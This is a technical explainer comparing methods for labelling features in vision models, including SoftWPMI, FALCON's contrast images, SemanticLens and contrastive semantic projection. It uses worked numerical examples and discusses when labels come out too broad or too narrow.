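CLIP-Dissect's probabilities behave differently from the rates in the komondor table, where "dog" could describe every active image while "komondor" described 60% of them. In CLIP-Dissect, the probabilities of all the words on the list add up to 1 for each image, so a higher probability for "komondor" leaves less for "dog" and "puppy". If CLIP scores "komondor" as a closer match to an image than "dog", "komondor" has the higher probability even before any correction. Adding synonyms to the list also lowers the probability of the words already on it.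 A λ of 0.6 in CLIP-Dissect is therefore not the same strength of correction as 0.6 in the table, or as 0.2 in MILAN, which has its own scale.

The product creates a further problem. One odd image among the 28, on which the right word has a very low probability, can drag the whole product down. It is also unclear how many images should be in the set, and the right number probably differs between neurons. SoftWPMI deals with both problems by giving each image a probability m of belonging to the set. The factor that the image contributes changes from p(t | x) to

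(1 − m) + m · p(t | x)

If m = 1, this is the same as before, and if m = 0, the factor is 1 and the image has no effect. Oikarinen and Weng set m to 0.998 for the image with the highest activation, decreased it steadily to 0.97 for the 100th, and used 0 for the rest. Even when p(t | x) is almost zero, the factor can't fall below 0.002 for the top image or 0.03 for the 100th, which limits how much a single mismatch can lower a label's score. SoftWPMI also uses λ = 1.

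The table gives the full results of Oikarinen and Weng's comparison on output neurons, averaged over the four probing datasets. Besides cosine similarity and SoftWPMI, the comparison included plain WPMI and rank reorder, which ranks the images by their similarity to a word and checks how well the neuron's activations follow that ranking. The first column of results uses the 1,000 class names as candidates. The second uses 20,000 common words and scores the chosen word by how similar its meaning is to the class name.

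| Matching function | Correct class name | Similarity in meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity | 10.4% | 0.258 |
| Rank reorder | 68.4% | 0.426 |
| WPMI | 61.2% | 0.448 |
| SoftWPMI | 76.8% | 0.453 |

SoftWPMI comes first in both columns, but this is weak evidence that the frequency correction itself helps. Rank reorder uses no base rate and still picked the correct class name more often than WPMI. The comparison doesn't include WPMI or SoftWPMI with λ = 0, which would show how much the correction contributes. WPMI and SoftWPMI also differ in the value of λ, the number of images, the constant in the softmax and the use of soft membership.

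The advantage of SoftWPMI also varies a lot with the images. With CIFAR-100, which has no dogs or birds, accuracy rose from 23.8% under plain WPMI to 46.2% under SoftWPMI, and with Broden it rose from 47.1% to 70.5%. With ImageNet validation images the gain was much smaller, from 87.0% to 95.0%. With those same images and the list of 20,000 words, plain WPMI was slightly ahead, at 0.530 against 0.526. This is probably because soft membership helps most when many of the top images don't show the right concept.

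Output neurons are also an unusually easy case for this kind of base rate, because each has its own class and no correct label fits many of them. A hidden layer might contain 40 neurons that respond to dogs in general. "Dog" would be the right label for all 40, but the penalty would lower its score each time. Oikarinen and Weng chose the settings for plain WPMI because they worked best on the output neurons of the same kind of network, so there is little reason to expect those settings to be best elsewhere. Oikarinen and colleagues later tested WPMI as a way of scoring finished labels and found that its ability to detect overly broad labels depended on such settings.

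### Broad features and rare companions

Correcting for frequency can produce the wrong label when a feature really is broad. Suppose a feature responds to all dogs, which appear in 6,000 of a dataset's 50,000 images. A labelling method looks at only the top 50 images, and by chance five of them show the same breed. If that breed appears in 50 images across the whole dataset, its base rate is 0.001. At λ = 0.6 the breed scores 1.84 and "dog" scores 1.27, so the method picks the breed, which describes a tenth of the top images, over "dog", which describes all of them. The error comes from treating the other 5,950 dog images as inactive when they also activate the feature, but less strongly. At λ = 0.2 "dog" would score well above the breed, but that weaker correction allows more labels that are too general.

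The same bias towards rare words can favour a co-occurring concept over the one that activates the feature. Stripes appear on many things other than zebras, so "zebra" usually has a lower base rate and is penalised less. This may partly explain why CLIP-Dissect labelled a probable stripe detector "zebra", though Oikarinen and Weng attribute the mistake more generally to the method's difficulty in distinguishing a concept from objects that often appear with it.

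When two concepts are equally rare and nearly always appear together, the correction doesn't change the gap between their scores. Suppose a feature responds to spider webs, and "spider" and "web" each appear in 60 of the 50,000 captions. Among the feature's top 50 images, 49 captions mention the spider and 48 mention the web, since people tend to write about the animal. "Spider" therefore leads by log(49/48), or about 0.02. Because the two words have the same base rate, the formula subtracts the same amount from both, and the lead stays the same at every value of λ.

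Outside the top 50, 11 images have "spider" in the caption and 12 have "web". If the images of empty webs activate the feature almost as strongly as the top 50 do, and the images of spiders without webs hardly activate it, then "web" is the right label. We can't tell this from a base rate, because it depends only on how many of those images there are, not on how strongly each one activates the feature.

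## How does a check against weakly activating images work?

A contrast check compares the concepts in images that strongly activate the feature with the concepts in similar-looking images that activate it only weakly. Unlike a base rate, it takes the activations into account.

This check is a matched comparison. For example, two photographs of a spider on a leaf might be alike except that one also shows a web. If only the photograph with the web activates the feature, the web can explain the difference, but the spider and the leaf can't, because they appear in both photographs.

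The comparison needs many images because real photographs differ in more than one way, and it is better at ruling labels out than at confirming them. If a concept is common in the weakly activating images, it is a poor label, because the feature stays weak when the concept is present. A concept missing from those images may be what activates the feature, or it may only tend to appear alongside what does. For example, photographs of webs are often close-ups with a blurred background. If the weakly activating images lack both the web and the blur, the comparison can't show which of the two matters.

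### FALCON's rule

FALCON takes its contrast images from the same probing dataset as the highly activating ones. For each image j, the vision model produces a vector h, which Kalibhat and colleagues scale to length 1. To study feature i, they separate its activation, h(j, i), from the rest of the vector, h(j, rest). They then average the rest over the highly activating images. The result, m, describes a typical highly activating image without using feature i. The set of contrast images is

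L = { j : h(j, i) < ε and h(j, rest) · m ≥ β }

Here ε is the feature's mean activation over the dataset, and β is 0.7. In a contrast image, feature i therefore activates below its mean, and the remaining features have a dot product of at least 0.7 with the average of the highly activating images.

To see how the two conditions work together, suppose a model has only four features, which stand for cords, dogs, whiteness and grass, and we want to label the cord feature. Its mean is 0.05, and its highly activating images average 0.6 on dogs, 0.5 on whiteness and 0.3 on grass.

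| Image | Cords | Dog | White | Grass | Dot product | Contrast image? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Komondor | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.34 | 0.72 | No, cords too high |
| White poodle | 0.00 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.28 | 0.83 | Yes |
| White car on a lawn | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.58 | No, too different |

FALCON then captions the contrast images and extracts words from the captions, as it did for the highly activating images. The only difference is that it uses whole images instead of crops, probably because a weakly active feature has no clear region to crop to. The extracted words go into the discard set, which already contains words like "photo" that FALCON removes for every feature. The label consists of the high-scoring words that are not in the discard set.

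An image just below the mean meets the limit on activation but can still activate the feature a little. However, FALCON's highly activating images are at least 16 standard deviations above the model's overall mean, far from the weakly activating ones, and the method ignores the images in between.

### The komondor and the ambulance

For the komondor feature, number 10 in a SimCLR model, FALCON deleted the two highest-scoring words, "dog" and "white", because the captions of the contrast images also yielded them. It kept "komondor", which ranked only fifth, along with "shaggy", "coat" and "corded".

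The deletions are convincing because a feature that activates weakly on white dogs is not a white-dog detector. The survival of "coat" is less informative because FALCON compares captions, so a word can survive even when both sets of images show the thing it names. Nearly every dog has a coat, so the contrast images very likely showed coats too, but their captions didn't mention them often enough for the word to be removed, perhaps because people write about a dog's coat mainly when it is unusual.

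Feature 337 of the same model responds to ambulances. Its contrast images show other vehicles that match the ambulances in almost every respect, and words like "vehicle" and "van" fit both sets. The check left "ambulance" and "side", which Kalibhat and colleagues read as the side view of an emergency vehicle. "Ambulance" is well supported because the vehicles in the contrast images have roughly the same general shape. "Side" has the same problem as "coat". Captions seldom mention the camera angle, so the word could pass the check even if every contrast image also showed a vehicle from the side.

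### Spider or web?

A contrast check can separate two concepts that have the same base rate. Suppose a dataset has 50,000 captioned images, with "spider" in 500 captions and "web" in 500. The captions of a feature's 50 most activating images all contain both words. Each word is then 100 times as common among these images as in the whole dataset, so correcting for frequency can't separate them. Now suppose that of 50 weakly activating contrast images, 45 contain spiders and only 2 contain webs.

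| | Spider | Web |
|---|---|---|
| Highly activating images with the concept | 50 of 50 | 50 of 50 |
| All images with the concept | 500 of 50,000 | 500 of 50,000 |
| Contrast images with the concept | 45 of 50 | 2 of 50 |
| Precision within the 100 compared images | 50/95 = 53% | 50/52 = 96% |

Half of the 100 compared images are highly activating, so "spider", with a precision of 53%, predicts activation barely better than chance, while "web" predicts it almost perfectly.

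Almost none of the 450 images with webs outside the top 50 are in the contrast set. If the feature responds to webs, most of those images activate it above its mean, so the rule excludes them. The base rate counted all 450 against "web", just as it counted 450 images against "spider", but the contrast check counts only the ones on which the feature is weak.

FALCON would also discard "spider" and keep "web" if it applies its usual Word Score threshold of 0.08 to the contrast images. With a caption similarity of 0.30 throughout, "spider" would score 0.9 × 0.30 = 0.27 and "web" would score 0.04 × 0.30 = 0.012. Some threshold is necessary because a rule that deleted every word found in any contrast image would also delete "web", even though the two webs might be very faint or their captions might be wrong.

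Bouanani and colleagues found a similar pattern in the real SAE feature that several methods had labelled "spider". The feature's contrast images contained arachnids and insects but no cobwebs, which they say is why their own method labelled it "spider web".

### Choosing the contrast images

The outcome depends on which images are in the contrast set. Random images are the simplest choice, but they don't control for anything. In the invented dataset, only 450 of the 49,950 images outside the top 50 contain a spider, so a random 50 of them would contain no spider about 64% of the time. "Spider" would then look like a perfect label. With a larger sample, we would mostly be estimating the word's base rate, which we already know.

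Hoang, Vu and Thai (2024), in *LLM-assisted Concept Discovery*, make a similar argument about testing a finished label. In their example, a neuron responds to golden retrievers, and "pembroke", a breed of corgi, is a wrong candidate label. If the comparison images show only animals other than dogs, both labels will probably score well, because the neuron activates weakly on all of those images. Low activation on pembrokes is much stronger evidence for "golden retriever".

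Hoang and colleagues therefore have a language model name close relatives of the candidate label from the same broader category, and they generate images of these. This holds the category constant, but the comparison images depend on the proposed label instead of on the images that activate the feature. For the label "spider", the relatives might be scorpions and ticks. Comparing spiders with scorpions would keep the kind of animal roughly the same, but not the presence of a web.

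FALCON instead looks for neighbours in the model's own space, to hold constant what the model's other features encode. An advantage is that images count as alike when the model under study represents them similarly. But the rule only requires high total similarity, so individual features can still differ. In the four-feature example, the poodle had a higher dot product than the komondor because having more "dog" and "white" outweighed having less "grass".

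The rule also works badly when several features encode nearly the same thing. Suppose three features all respond to corded coats. To label one of them, FALCON looks for images that match on the other two. Most of those images will also show corded coats and will usually activate the first feature, so few can serve as contrast images. The few that do may put "corded" in the discard set, although it is the right word.

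Bouanani and colleagues choose contrast images one at a time. For each of the 30 highly activating images x⁺, they take the image with the greatest CLIP similarity to it, among all those that activate the feature below its mean μ:

x⁻ = argmax CLIP similarity(x⁺, x), over images x with a(x) < μ

This holds constant what CLIP encodes about each image. The difference from FALCON matters most when the highly activating images are varied. The highly activating images for one SAE feature in the experiments showed women in various settings. The contrast images mostly showed men, and after seeing both sets, a model proposed labels that focused on women instead of on what people were doing. FALCON would have compared every candidate with a single average of all the settings.

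Their rule also sets no minimum similarity, so every image gets a partner, however dissimilar. That makes it easier to apply than FALCON's rule, which can leave the contrast set empty. But an empty set alerts users to a problem, and they can easily miss a poor match unless they check the similarities. The same image can also be the partner of several others, so 30 pairs may contain fewer than 30 different contrast images. Bouanani and colleagues list more diverse retrieval and generated contrast images as future work.

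They also note that CLIP's blind spots affect which images are chosen. If CLIP hardly registers how dense a pattern is, it might still pair a dense pattern with a sparse one, which would be a useful comparison. But a method that then relies on CLIP to name the difference would probably miss it.

Contrast images can also be too similar to the images they are compared with. In the skin-lesion experiment by Bouanani and colleagues, the two sets of images had an average CLIP similarity of 0.96. Their method subtracts what paired images share instead of deleting words, and at full strength it also removed much of the useful information.

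### When contrast images are missing or misleading

Some features have no contrast images. Kalibhat and colleagues mark one of their illustrated feature groups "No lowly activating images". Without these images, FALCON cannot run the contrast check on a label and can only discard words that are on its fixed list.

The check can miss a spurious label because of the dataset. If every cat in the dataset sits in a carton, no cat image activates the carton feature weakly, so the check can't rule out the label "cat". Bouanani and colleagues warn that small or specialised datasets may lack good contrast images.

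FALCON's formula can also exclude images that would make good comparisons. The vectors have length 1, so an image's dot product with the average m can't be greater than the length of m, which is short when the highly activating images are unlike one another. Suppose half of them show mushrooms, half show rockets, and the two halves have no features in common. An image that matches the mushrooms perfectly then has a dot product of at most 0.5, because the rockets contribute nothing to it. It fails the test at 0.7, even if it would be a good comparison for the mushrooms.

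Kalibhat and colleagues say that they chose both ε and β empirically and that a larger β gives truer counterfactuals, but they don't report how the labels change with β. They adjust the threshold for highly activating images to each model but give only one value for β. A limit of 0.7 excludes little in a model where unrelated images usually have a dot product of 0.6, but it excludes much more in a model where the usual figure is 0.1.

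The discard set also causes problems because it filters words without considering their meaning. If the contrast captions say "dog", FALCON deletes "dog" but not "puppy" or "canine". It would probably also keep phrases that contain a discarded word, such as "wild dog", which appears in its label for another SimCLR feature. FALCON could also delete words it should keep. A contrast image might show a person in a winter coat beside a dog, and enough captions of this kind would delete "coat" from the komondor's label, where it refers to the dog's fur.

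Generic words often pass the check. Kalibhat and colleagues list the five most frequent concepts in the labels for six models. "White" and "head" are on all six lists, and "brown" is on five. Some of these labels may be right, since a group of features can respond to brown heads. But Kalibhat and colleagues call such words general attributes that are frequent in ImageNet. If the check removed every word that also fits many weakly activating images, these words would probably be much rarer in the labels.

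Even a correct deletion can make a label harder to understand. Someone who has never heard of a komondor might read "shaggy, coat, komondor, corded" and picture a piece of clothing. "Dog" doesn't distinguish the highly activating images from the contrast images, but it tells the reader what kind of thing the other words describe. Bouanani and colleagues similarly object that a concept can be partly relevant, so deleting it entirely may leave a less accurate label. A method could keep the information by showing the deleted words separately, as in "komondor, corded (compared with other white dogs)", or by lowering their scores instead of deleting them.

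### Feature groups and coverage

This applies only to features that pass FALCON's first selection, and most don't. Kalibhat and colleagues counted how many features in the final layer of seven ResNet-50 models had more than 10 images above the activation threshold.

| Model | Threshold | Features that qualified |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 0.27 | 0.68% |
| SwAV | 0.31 | 6.00% |
| SimSiam | 0.32 | 8.00% |
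| DINO | 0.14 | 16.66% |
| MoCo | 0.34 | 17.70% |
| SimCLR | 0.34 | 21.92% |
| BYOL | 0.24 | 25.63% |

Five of the seven models were below 20%. In the supervised network, which learned from class labels, only about 14 of the 2,048 features in this layer qualified.

The shares are low largely because the threshold is high. The squares of an image's 2,048 activations add up to 1. To reach 0.34, a feature must account for 0.34², or about 12%, of that total, whereas an equal split would give each feature 0.05%. A feature that responds to some concept reliably but less strongly would never reach the threshold.

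The coverage figure therefore doesn't measure how many features have a recognisable meaning. Hoang and colleagues ran FALCON's official code on the first 100 output neurons of an ImageNet classifier. Each of these neurons has a known meaning because it stands for a class, but FALCON labelled only 11. Their own method labelled 99, but that figure counts all labels, whether or not they are correct. The method gave the neurons for great white shark, tiger shark and hammerhead the same label, "sharks". It shows GPT-4V, a language model that accepts images, only highly activating images when requesting a label, so the model could not identify what separated the three.

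*CoSy* reports that fewer than 50 features met FALCON's original thresholds, and that in a ResNet-18 the method could be used only on layers 2 to 4. To compare FALCON with other methods on randomly chosen neurons, *CoSy* sets the thresholds to 0, so its main comparison tests a modified version of FALCON.

Some features that qualify still have no apparent shared concept. In a DINO model, Kalibhat and colleagues found that feature 188 responded to mushrooms and water towers, feature 763 to fly agaric mushrooms and underwater coral, and feature 1927 to rockets and morel mushrooms. Images that highly activated both 763 and 1927 were much more uniform, showing only the texture of morels. Images that activated 763 and 1007 together showed coral-reef patterns.

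To handle mixed features, Hoang and colleagues take the 50 most activating images and keep only the 36 that are closest together according to CLIP. One phrase is then more likely to fit all the remaining images, but for a feature like 188 the label might cover the mushrooms and leave out the water towers.

FALCON combines features instead. For each image, it records the set of features above the activation threshold, and images with the same set form a group. It keeps a group if it has more than 10 images and their average CLIP similarity is high enough. *CoSy* gives the limit as 0.8. Bouanani and colleagues object that this is a combinatorial search whose thresholds are very sensitive to the choice of model and dataset. The objection about thresholds seems right, but the search takes little computation, because the published pseudocode goes through the images once and there can't be more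 groups than images.

The procedure found 293 interpretable groups in SimCLR and 91 in the supervised network. Many groups had only one or two features, and the largest had nine. Kalibhat and colleagues conclude that groups explain a much larger part of the representation than single features do, but the number of groups doesn't show how much larger. If more than 10 images activate every feature in a group above the threshold, each feature has more than 10 such images and had already qualified on its own. At the same threshold, groups can therefore only help with features that qualified but had mixed images, like feature 763. Reaching the other features requires a lower threshold, which the authors suggest for groups.

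FALCON also adapts the contrast check to groups of features. It crops each image to the region where the heat maps of all the features overlap, and it requires every feature in the group to be weak in a contrast image. This requirement excludes some of the most useful contrast images. For example, a picture of a fly agaric activates feature 763 and probably not feature 1927, so it would show that "mushroom" is too broad a label for the pair. FALCON excludes that picture because feature 763 is active.

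## Should shared concepts be deleted, down-weighted or projected out?

FALCON deletes a word if the captions of the contrast images also yield it, so "dog" is either kept in the komondor's label or removed entirely. Bouanani and colleagues tested three gentler ways of using contrast images. The simplest scores every candidate label on the highly activating images and on the contrast images, then subtracts the second score from the first. The second subtracts the average CLIP vector of the contrast images from that of the highly activating images, then looks for the label closest to the result. The third, their own Contrastive Semantic Projection (CSP), takes one pair of images at a time and removes from the highly activating image's vector the part that lies in the direction of the contrast image's vector.

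All three extend SemanticLens, a labelling method that uses no contrast images.

### SemanticLens: comparing labels with an average image

Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, represent each feature as a single vector in CLIP's space. They take the images that activate the feature most, crop each one to the region that contributed to the activation, encode the crops and average the results. In their ImageNet experiments, 30 images were enough for the average to settle. If p₁ to p_K are the encoded images, the average is

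P = (1/K) Σ pₖ

and the feature's label is the candidate whose text vector t has the highest cosine similarity to P.

Dreyer and colleagues describe the averaging as a way to reduce background noise. A sofa that appears in two of the 30 images contributes little to P, but a cat that appears in 25 of them contributes a lot, even if the feature responds to cartons. When every image vector has length 1, the label closest to P also has the highest average similarity to the individual images. The score is therefore a graded version of recall and, like recall, is computed without the images that leave the feature inactive.

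SemanticLens subtracts the feature's similarity to an empty text prompt from each label's score. As the formula is written, this can't change which label scores highest, because it lowers every label's score for that feature by the same amount. It does affect whether the feature gets a label at all, since SemanticLens can leave a feature unlabelled when no candidate scores high enough. It also matters when someone searches a whole model for the feature closest to a concept. A subtraction can change the ranking of labels for one feature only if it differs between labels, which contrast images make possible.

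### Subtracting scores or averages

Let N be the average vector of the contrast images. The first two methods rank a label t by

P · t − N · t  (subtracting scores)

(P − N) · t  (subtracting averages)

These are the same number, because the dot product distributes over subtraction, but Bouanani and colleagues report slightly different results for the two. Their formulas don't show how they scaled the averages, but SemanticLens uses cosine similarity, which could explain the gap. The average of many unit vectors is shorter than 1, and more varied images make it shorter. Suppose P has length 0.9 and N has length 0.8. Cosine similarity divides each score by the length of the average, so subtracting cosine scores gives the contrast images 0.9/0.8, or about 1.13, times their weight in P − N. The two methods then differ only in how strongly they penalise the contrast images.

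Both lower a label's score by degrees, which is why Bouanani and colleagues describe score subtraction as a soft stand-in for FALCON. But the difference between two scores can be large even when neither is high. Suppose "spider" has a similarity of 0.32 to the highly activating images and 0.30 to the contrast images, while "spider web" has 0.31 and 0.18. The differences are 0.02 and 0.13, so "spider web", the right label, ranks first. If "trampoline" is also a candidate, with similarities of 0.12 and 0.02, its difference is 0.10, so it ranks above "spider" although it describes neither set of images. If "spider web" were missing from the list, the feature would be labeled "trampoline". FALCON avoids this particular mistake because it requires a word to score well on the highly activating images first, and adding that requirement to score subtraction would help.

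### Projecting out the contrast image

CSP pairs each highly activating image with the contrast image most similar to it. Let p and n be their CLIP vectors, both of length 1. The dot product p · n measures how much of p lies in the direction of n, so (p · n)n is the part of p that the two images share. CSP subtracts some or all of it:

v = p − γ(p · n)n

The parameter γ runs from 0 to 1. At γ = 0 nothing changes, and at γ = 1 the result is perpendicular to n, so it has no similarity to the contrast image.

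CSP then adds up the results for all the pairs, weighting each one by the feature's activation aₖ on the highly activating image:

V = Σ aₖvₖ

The label is the candidate whose dot product with V is highest. SemanticLens weights every image equally, so by these formulas CSP differs from it slightly even at γ = 0.

To see what the projection does to a label, suppose that an image is a mixture of the feature's real trigger c (a carton) and a co-occurring concept f (a cat), and that the contrast image shows only the cat:

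p = αc + βf,  n = f

With f of length 1, substituting these into the formula for v gives

v = αc + (1 − γ)βf − γα(c · f)f

The first term represents the carton and doesn't change, while the second represents the cat and shrinks as γ grows. The third is a side effect of removing the cat. If CLIP's vectors for "carton" and "cat" point partly in the same direction, removing the cat also removes that part of the carton. Bouanani and colleagues give the last term as γ(c · f)f, without α, which overstates the side effect when α is less than 1. This error affects only their explanation, because the method uses the exact formula.

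As a two-dimensional example, let "cat" be (1, 0), "carton" be (0.2, 0.98), and the highly activating image be p = (0.86, 0.51), which is about 0.76 of the cat vector plus 0.52 of the carton vector. The projection halves the first coordinate of p at γ = 0.5 and sets it to 0 at γ = 1. The last column shows the plain subtraction, p − n, for comparison.

| Label | No projection | γ = 0.5 | γ = 1 | Plain subtraction |
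|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 0.86 | 0.43 | 0.00 | −0.14 |
| carton | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.47 |

"Carton" scores higher than "cat" once γ exceeds about 0.27. Full projection lowers the score of "carton" by a quarter, and the entire loss comes from the first coordinate, which "carton" shares with "cat". At γ = 1, the paper's simplified formula would give "cat" a score of −0.10 instead of 0.

Real contrast images show more than the shared concept. If the cat in the contrast image is lying on a sofa, n points partly towards "sofa". The projection then removes less of the cat and gives v a negative component for "sofa", even though the first image has no sofa. Labels that CLIP places far from "sofa" then score slightly higher than they should. Bouanani and colleagues mention such distortions as a reason to keep γ below 1. Using many pairs should also help, because the cat appears in every contrast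 image, while other content, such as a sofa or a lawn, varies.

### How different are the methods?

Multiplying out CSP's formula gives the score of a label t as

Σ aₖ[pₖ · t − γ(pₖ · nₖ)(nₖ · t)]

For each pair, this is the label's similarity to the highly activating image minus a multiple of its similarity to the contrast image. CSP therefore also subtracts scores, but differs in that its penalty depends on how similar the two images are.

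Plain subtraction always removes all of n, which for a pair with similarity s is the same as using CSP with γ = 1/s and is stronger than full projection. The equivalent γ is 1.04 at s = 0.96, so plain subtraction hardly differs from full projection there, but it rises to 2 at s = 0.5. Plain subtraction therefore exceeds the real overlap most when the contrast image is a poor match, which is when its contents are least informative. CSP automatically reduces the penalty for such pairs, which is useful because its selection rule gives every image a contrast image, however dissimilar.

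It also means that CSP depends on which contrast image is paired with which highly activating image. Shuffling the contrast images would change every coefficient in CSP, but would leave P − N unchanged in plain subtraction.

This is a plausible reason why CSP did better than plain subtraction in the tests by Bouanani and colleagues. But CSP also weights images by activation, and the formulas for the two simpler methods do not, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the projection.

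In the published sum for CSP, each vₖ has an asterisk that the paper doesn't define. It may mean that each vector is rescaled to length 1 before summing. Without rescaling, full projection for a pair with similarity s leaves a vector of length √(1 − s²), which is 0.28 when s is 0.96 and 0.87 when s is 0.5. The less similar pair would then count about three times as much in the sum. Rescaling would give both pairs the same weight, but it would also magnify any noise in the small remainder from the more similar pair.

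### When projection removes too much

Besides correcting "spider" to "spider web", CSP gave the more specific label "thatch palm" to a ResNet-50 feature that responded to images of palms at resorts. SemanticLens labelled the feature "resort area", and Linear Explanations, which fits concept scores to a feature's activations over the whole dataset, labelled it "palm". Bouanani and colleagues explain that the contrast images suppressed unrelated outdoor scenery. This explains well why CSP didn't choose "resort area", but it doesn't show that "thatch palm" is better than "palm". Showing that would require contrast images that include other kinds of palm.

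The same operation turned a correct label into a wrong one for an SAE feature that responds to elephants. Methods without contrast images labelled it "elephant". The contrast images showed other animals from the same habitat, and CSP at γ = 1 chose "elephant tree", a plant. With γ = 0.5 it chose "African elephant". Bouanani and colleagues use the term over-projection for this failure, in which the contrast images share part of the real concept and the projection removes that part too.

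A variation on the earlier example shows the same pattern. Let the shared direction (1, 0) now stand for "animal", and keep p = (0.86, 0.51) as the highly activating image. Suppose "elephant" is (0.8, 0.6), since an elephant is an animal, and "elephant tree" is (0.3, 0.95), since the term contains the word "elephant" but names a plant.

| Label | No projection | γ = 0.5 | γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
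| animal | 0.86 | 0.43 | 0.00 |
| elephant | 0.99 | 0.65 | 0.31 |
| elephant tree | 0.74 | 0.61 | 0.48 |

The projection correctly eliminates "animal", but it weakens "elephant" more than "elephant tree" because more of the meaning of "elephant" lies in the removed direction. Once γ exceeds about 0.58, the wrong label, "elephant tree", ranks above "elephant".

The contrast images in this case were reasonable because they kept the habitat the same and changed the species, as a matched comparison should. FALCON would probably have handled them well, deleting "animal" and keeping "elephant", provided that the captions of the other animals didn't mention elephants. It compares words without using their meanings, so it also keeps "canine" after deleting "dog". Projection avoids this mistake because the two words have similar vectors. It penalises near-synonyms of a shared concept, but also more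 specific concepts that include it.

Requiring candidates to score highly before the projection would remove labels like "trampoline", but might not remove "elephant tree", which probably resembles pictures of elephants more than most labels do.

Bouanani and colleagues tested a lower γ as the remedy, but it can leave a label too broad. One ResNet-101 feature activates on natural scenery with many trees. When the candidates included "natural forest setting", CSP selected it at γ = 1, but at γ = 0.5, the setting that fixed the elephant example, it kept the generic label "outdoor scene".

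The best γ also depends on the images. Bouanani and colleagues got their best results with γ at or near 1 for photographs, and around 0.4 or 0.5 for skin lesions once they had added generated candidates. For a pair with a similarity of 0.96, the average for the lesion images, full projection leaves only about 8% of the vector's squared length. The shorter length doesn't itself affect which label is closest, but what remains may consist largely of incidental differences, such as lighting or the angle of the photograph. At γ = 0.5, the part along the contrast image still has a length of 0.48, compared with 0.28 for everything else, so the vector still resembles a skin lesion.

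Bouanani and colleagues say choosing γ in a principled way is an open problem and suggest calibrating it on held-out data. A single value for a whole model would still be a compromise if different features need different strengths, as with the elephant and the trees.

### Contrastive prompting

Deletion, subtraction and projection can only choose among existing candidates, so Bouanani and colleagues also use the contrast images earlier, to generate the candidates.

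They give a vision-language model two grids of nine images each. The first holds the images that activate the feature most, and the second holds their contrast images. They ask the model for three visual concepts, of at most four words each, that are present in all the images of the first grid and absent from the second. In the comparison prompt, they show the model only the first grid and ask for three concepts that all its images share.

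With the single-grid prompt, a label only has to fit all nine images, so "animal" is acceptable for nine pictures of pets. The two-grid prompt rules out "animal" if the second grid shows bears and monkeys. Bouanani and colleagues illustrate the benefit with two candidate labels for the carton feature, "cat in carton" and "carton".

The generated phrases are added to a standard list, the class names of the large image collection ImageNet-21k, and CSP or another scoring method picks a label from the combined list. With candidates from the single-grid prompt, CSP labelled one SAE feature "animals in snow". The two-grid prompt added "snow-covered ground", and CSP chose that instead. For the forest feature, the new candidate "natural forest setting" replaced CSP's earlier choice, "cedar of Lebanon", which named a single kind of tree and activated the feature less strongly.

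Contrastive prompting can make a label broader as well as narrower. A broader label is an improvement if the old one was too narrow, as "cedar of Lebanon" probably was. The benefit is less clear for a ResNet feature that CSP labelled "rink" with the single-grid candidates and "indoor activities" with the two-grid ones. The new label activated the feature more strongly in the paper's test, but it also covers many scenes unrelated to rinks.

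The prompt sets stricter criteria than the images usually meet. A model that followed it exactly would have to reject "web" because of one faint web in the second grid or one unusual image without a web in the first. In practice a model may overlook such exceptions, but users can't set how many to allow, unlike with a threshold or γ. CSP is less sensitive to exceptions because it adds up evidence from 30 pairs.

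The model must also be able to name the difference. For the skin-lesion images, Bouanani and colleagues found that the open models from their other experiments tended to give generic, non-medical labels, so they switched to GPT-5.2. With GPT-5.2's candidate labels, the label for one feature changed from "hair shafts present" to "dense scalp hairs".

### Adding the general concept back

Names usually combine a general concept with a specific one, as "baked potato" does. Contrast methods isolate the specific part, "baked", which may not make sense alone. Wittenmayer, Rao and colleagues (2026) encountered the same problem in *INSIGHT*, although their model names SAE features without contrast images. They solve it by adding the general concept instead of removing it. The current version of the paper calls the model CFM.

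CFM uses a Matryoshka SAE, whose 8,192 features form six nested groups, each containing the one before it. Each group must reconstruct the input by itself. The early features therefore learn broad concepts, and the later ones learn details that the early ones leave out.

Each SAE feature has a decoder vector, which is what the feature contributes to the reconstruction. CFM's decoder vectors lie in CLIP's space, so Wittenmayer and colleagues can look for the word closest to each one. This works for the broad features, but a later feature's vector holds only what earlier features left out, and the closest word can be absurd. For the "baked potato" vector, it was "Inspiron", a line of laptops.

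The remedy requires knowing which broad features belong with which specific ones. CFM works this out from activations on image patches, small squares that each cover part of an image. For a specific feature i and a possible parent j, it computes

D = (activation of i on patches where j is also active) / (total activation of i)

If D is at least 0.75, j counts as a parent of i. For example, "potatoes" is a parent of "baked potato" because it is active nearly everywhere "baked potato" is. The reverse need not hold, since many potatoes are not baked.

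To name the feature, CFM adds its decoder vector dᵢ to those of its parents:

vector for i = b + 1.33(wᵢdᵢ + Σ Dⱼwⱼdⱼ)

Here b is a constant vector that the decoder adds to every reconstruction, and each w is a feature's average activation on the 30 patches that activate i most. The factor 1.33, which Wittenmayer and colleagues chose by trial, gives the features more weight relative to b. With "potatoes" added back, the closest label is sensible.

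"Inspiron" and "elephant tree" look like the same kind of mistake. In both cases, the method compared words with a vector that lacked the general concept, and the nearest word happened to fit what remained. CFM's vector lacked the concept because of how the SAE was trained, and CSP's because contrast images were subtracted. Still, the similarity suggests using the projected vector to find what is distinctive and the original vector to check that the label describes the images.

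Adding a parent is safe only if the parent is a more general version of the feature. With whole-image activations, "field" could become a parent of "cow", because cows usually stand in fields. Wittenmayer and colleagues use patches to avoid such errors, and they set the threshold of 0.75 by inspecting the resulting hierarchies. But patches can't separate things that occupy the same place. A spider in its web shares most of its patches with the threads, so "web" could pass the threshold as a parent of "spider". Adding its vector would then pull a correct "spider" label towards "spider web".

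## How can a test tell that a label is too broad or too narrow?

Different labelling methods often produce broader or narrower labels for the same feature. For one ResNet-50 feature, CSP produced "thatch palm" and Linear Explanations produced "palm". Deciding between such labels requires a test that scores the right label above both broader and narrower ones. Many common tests penalise only labels that are too broad or only labels that are too narrow.

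### Comparing two lists

Oikarinen and colleagues show that nearly all published tests compare two lists of numbers over the same images. One list, a, gives the feature's activation on each image. The other, c, gives the presence of the labeled concept, usually 1 if the image shows it and 0 if it doesn't. The concept list can come from human annotators, from a model such as CLIP, or from the prompts given to an image generator. A metric turns the two lists into one score. The test images should be different from those used to produce the label, because a label chosen to fit a set of images will score too well on them.

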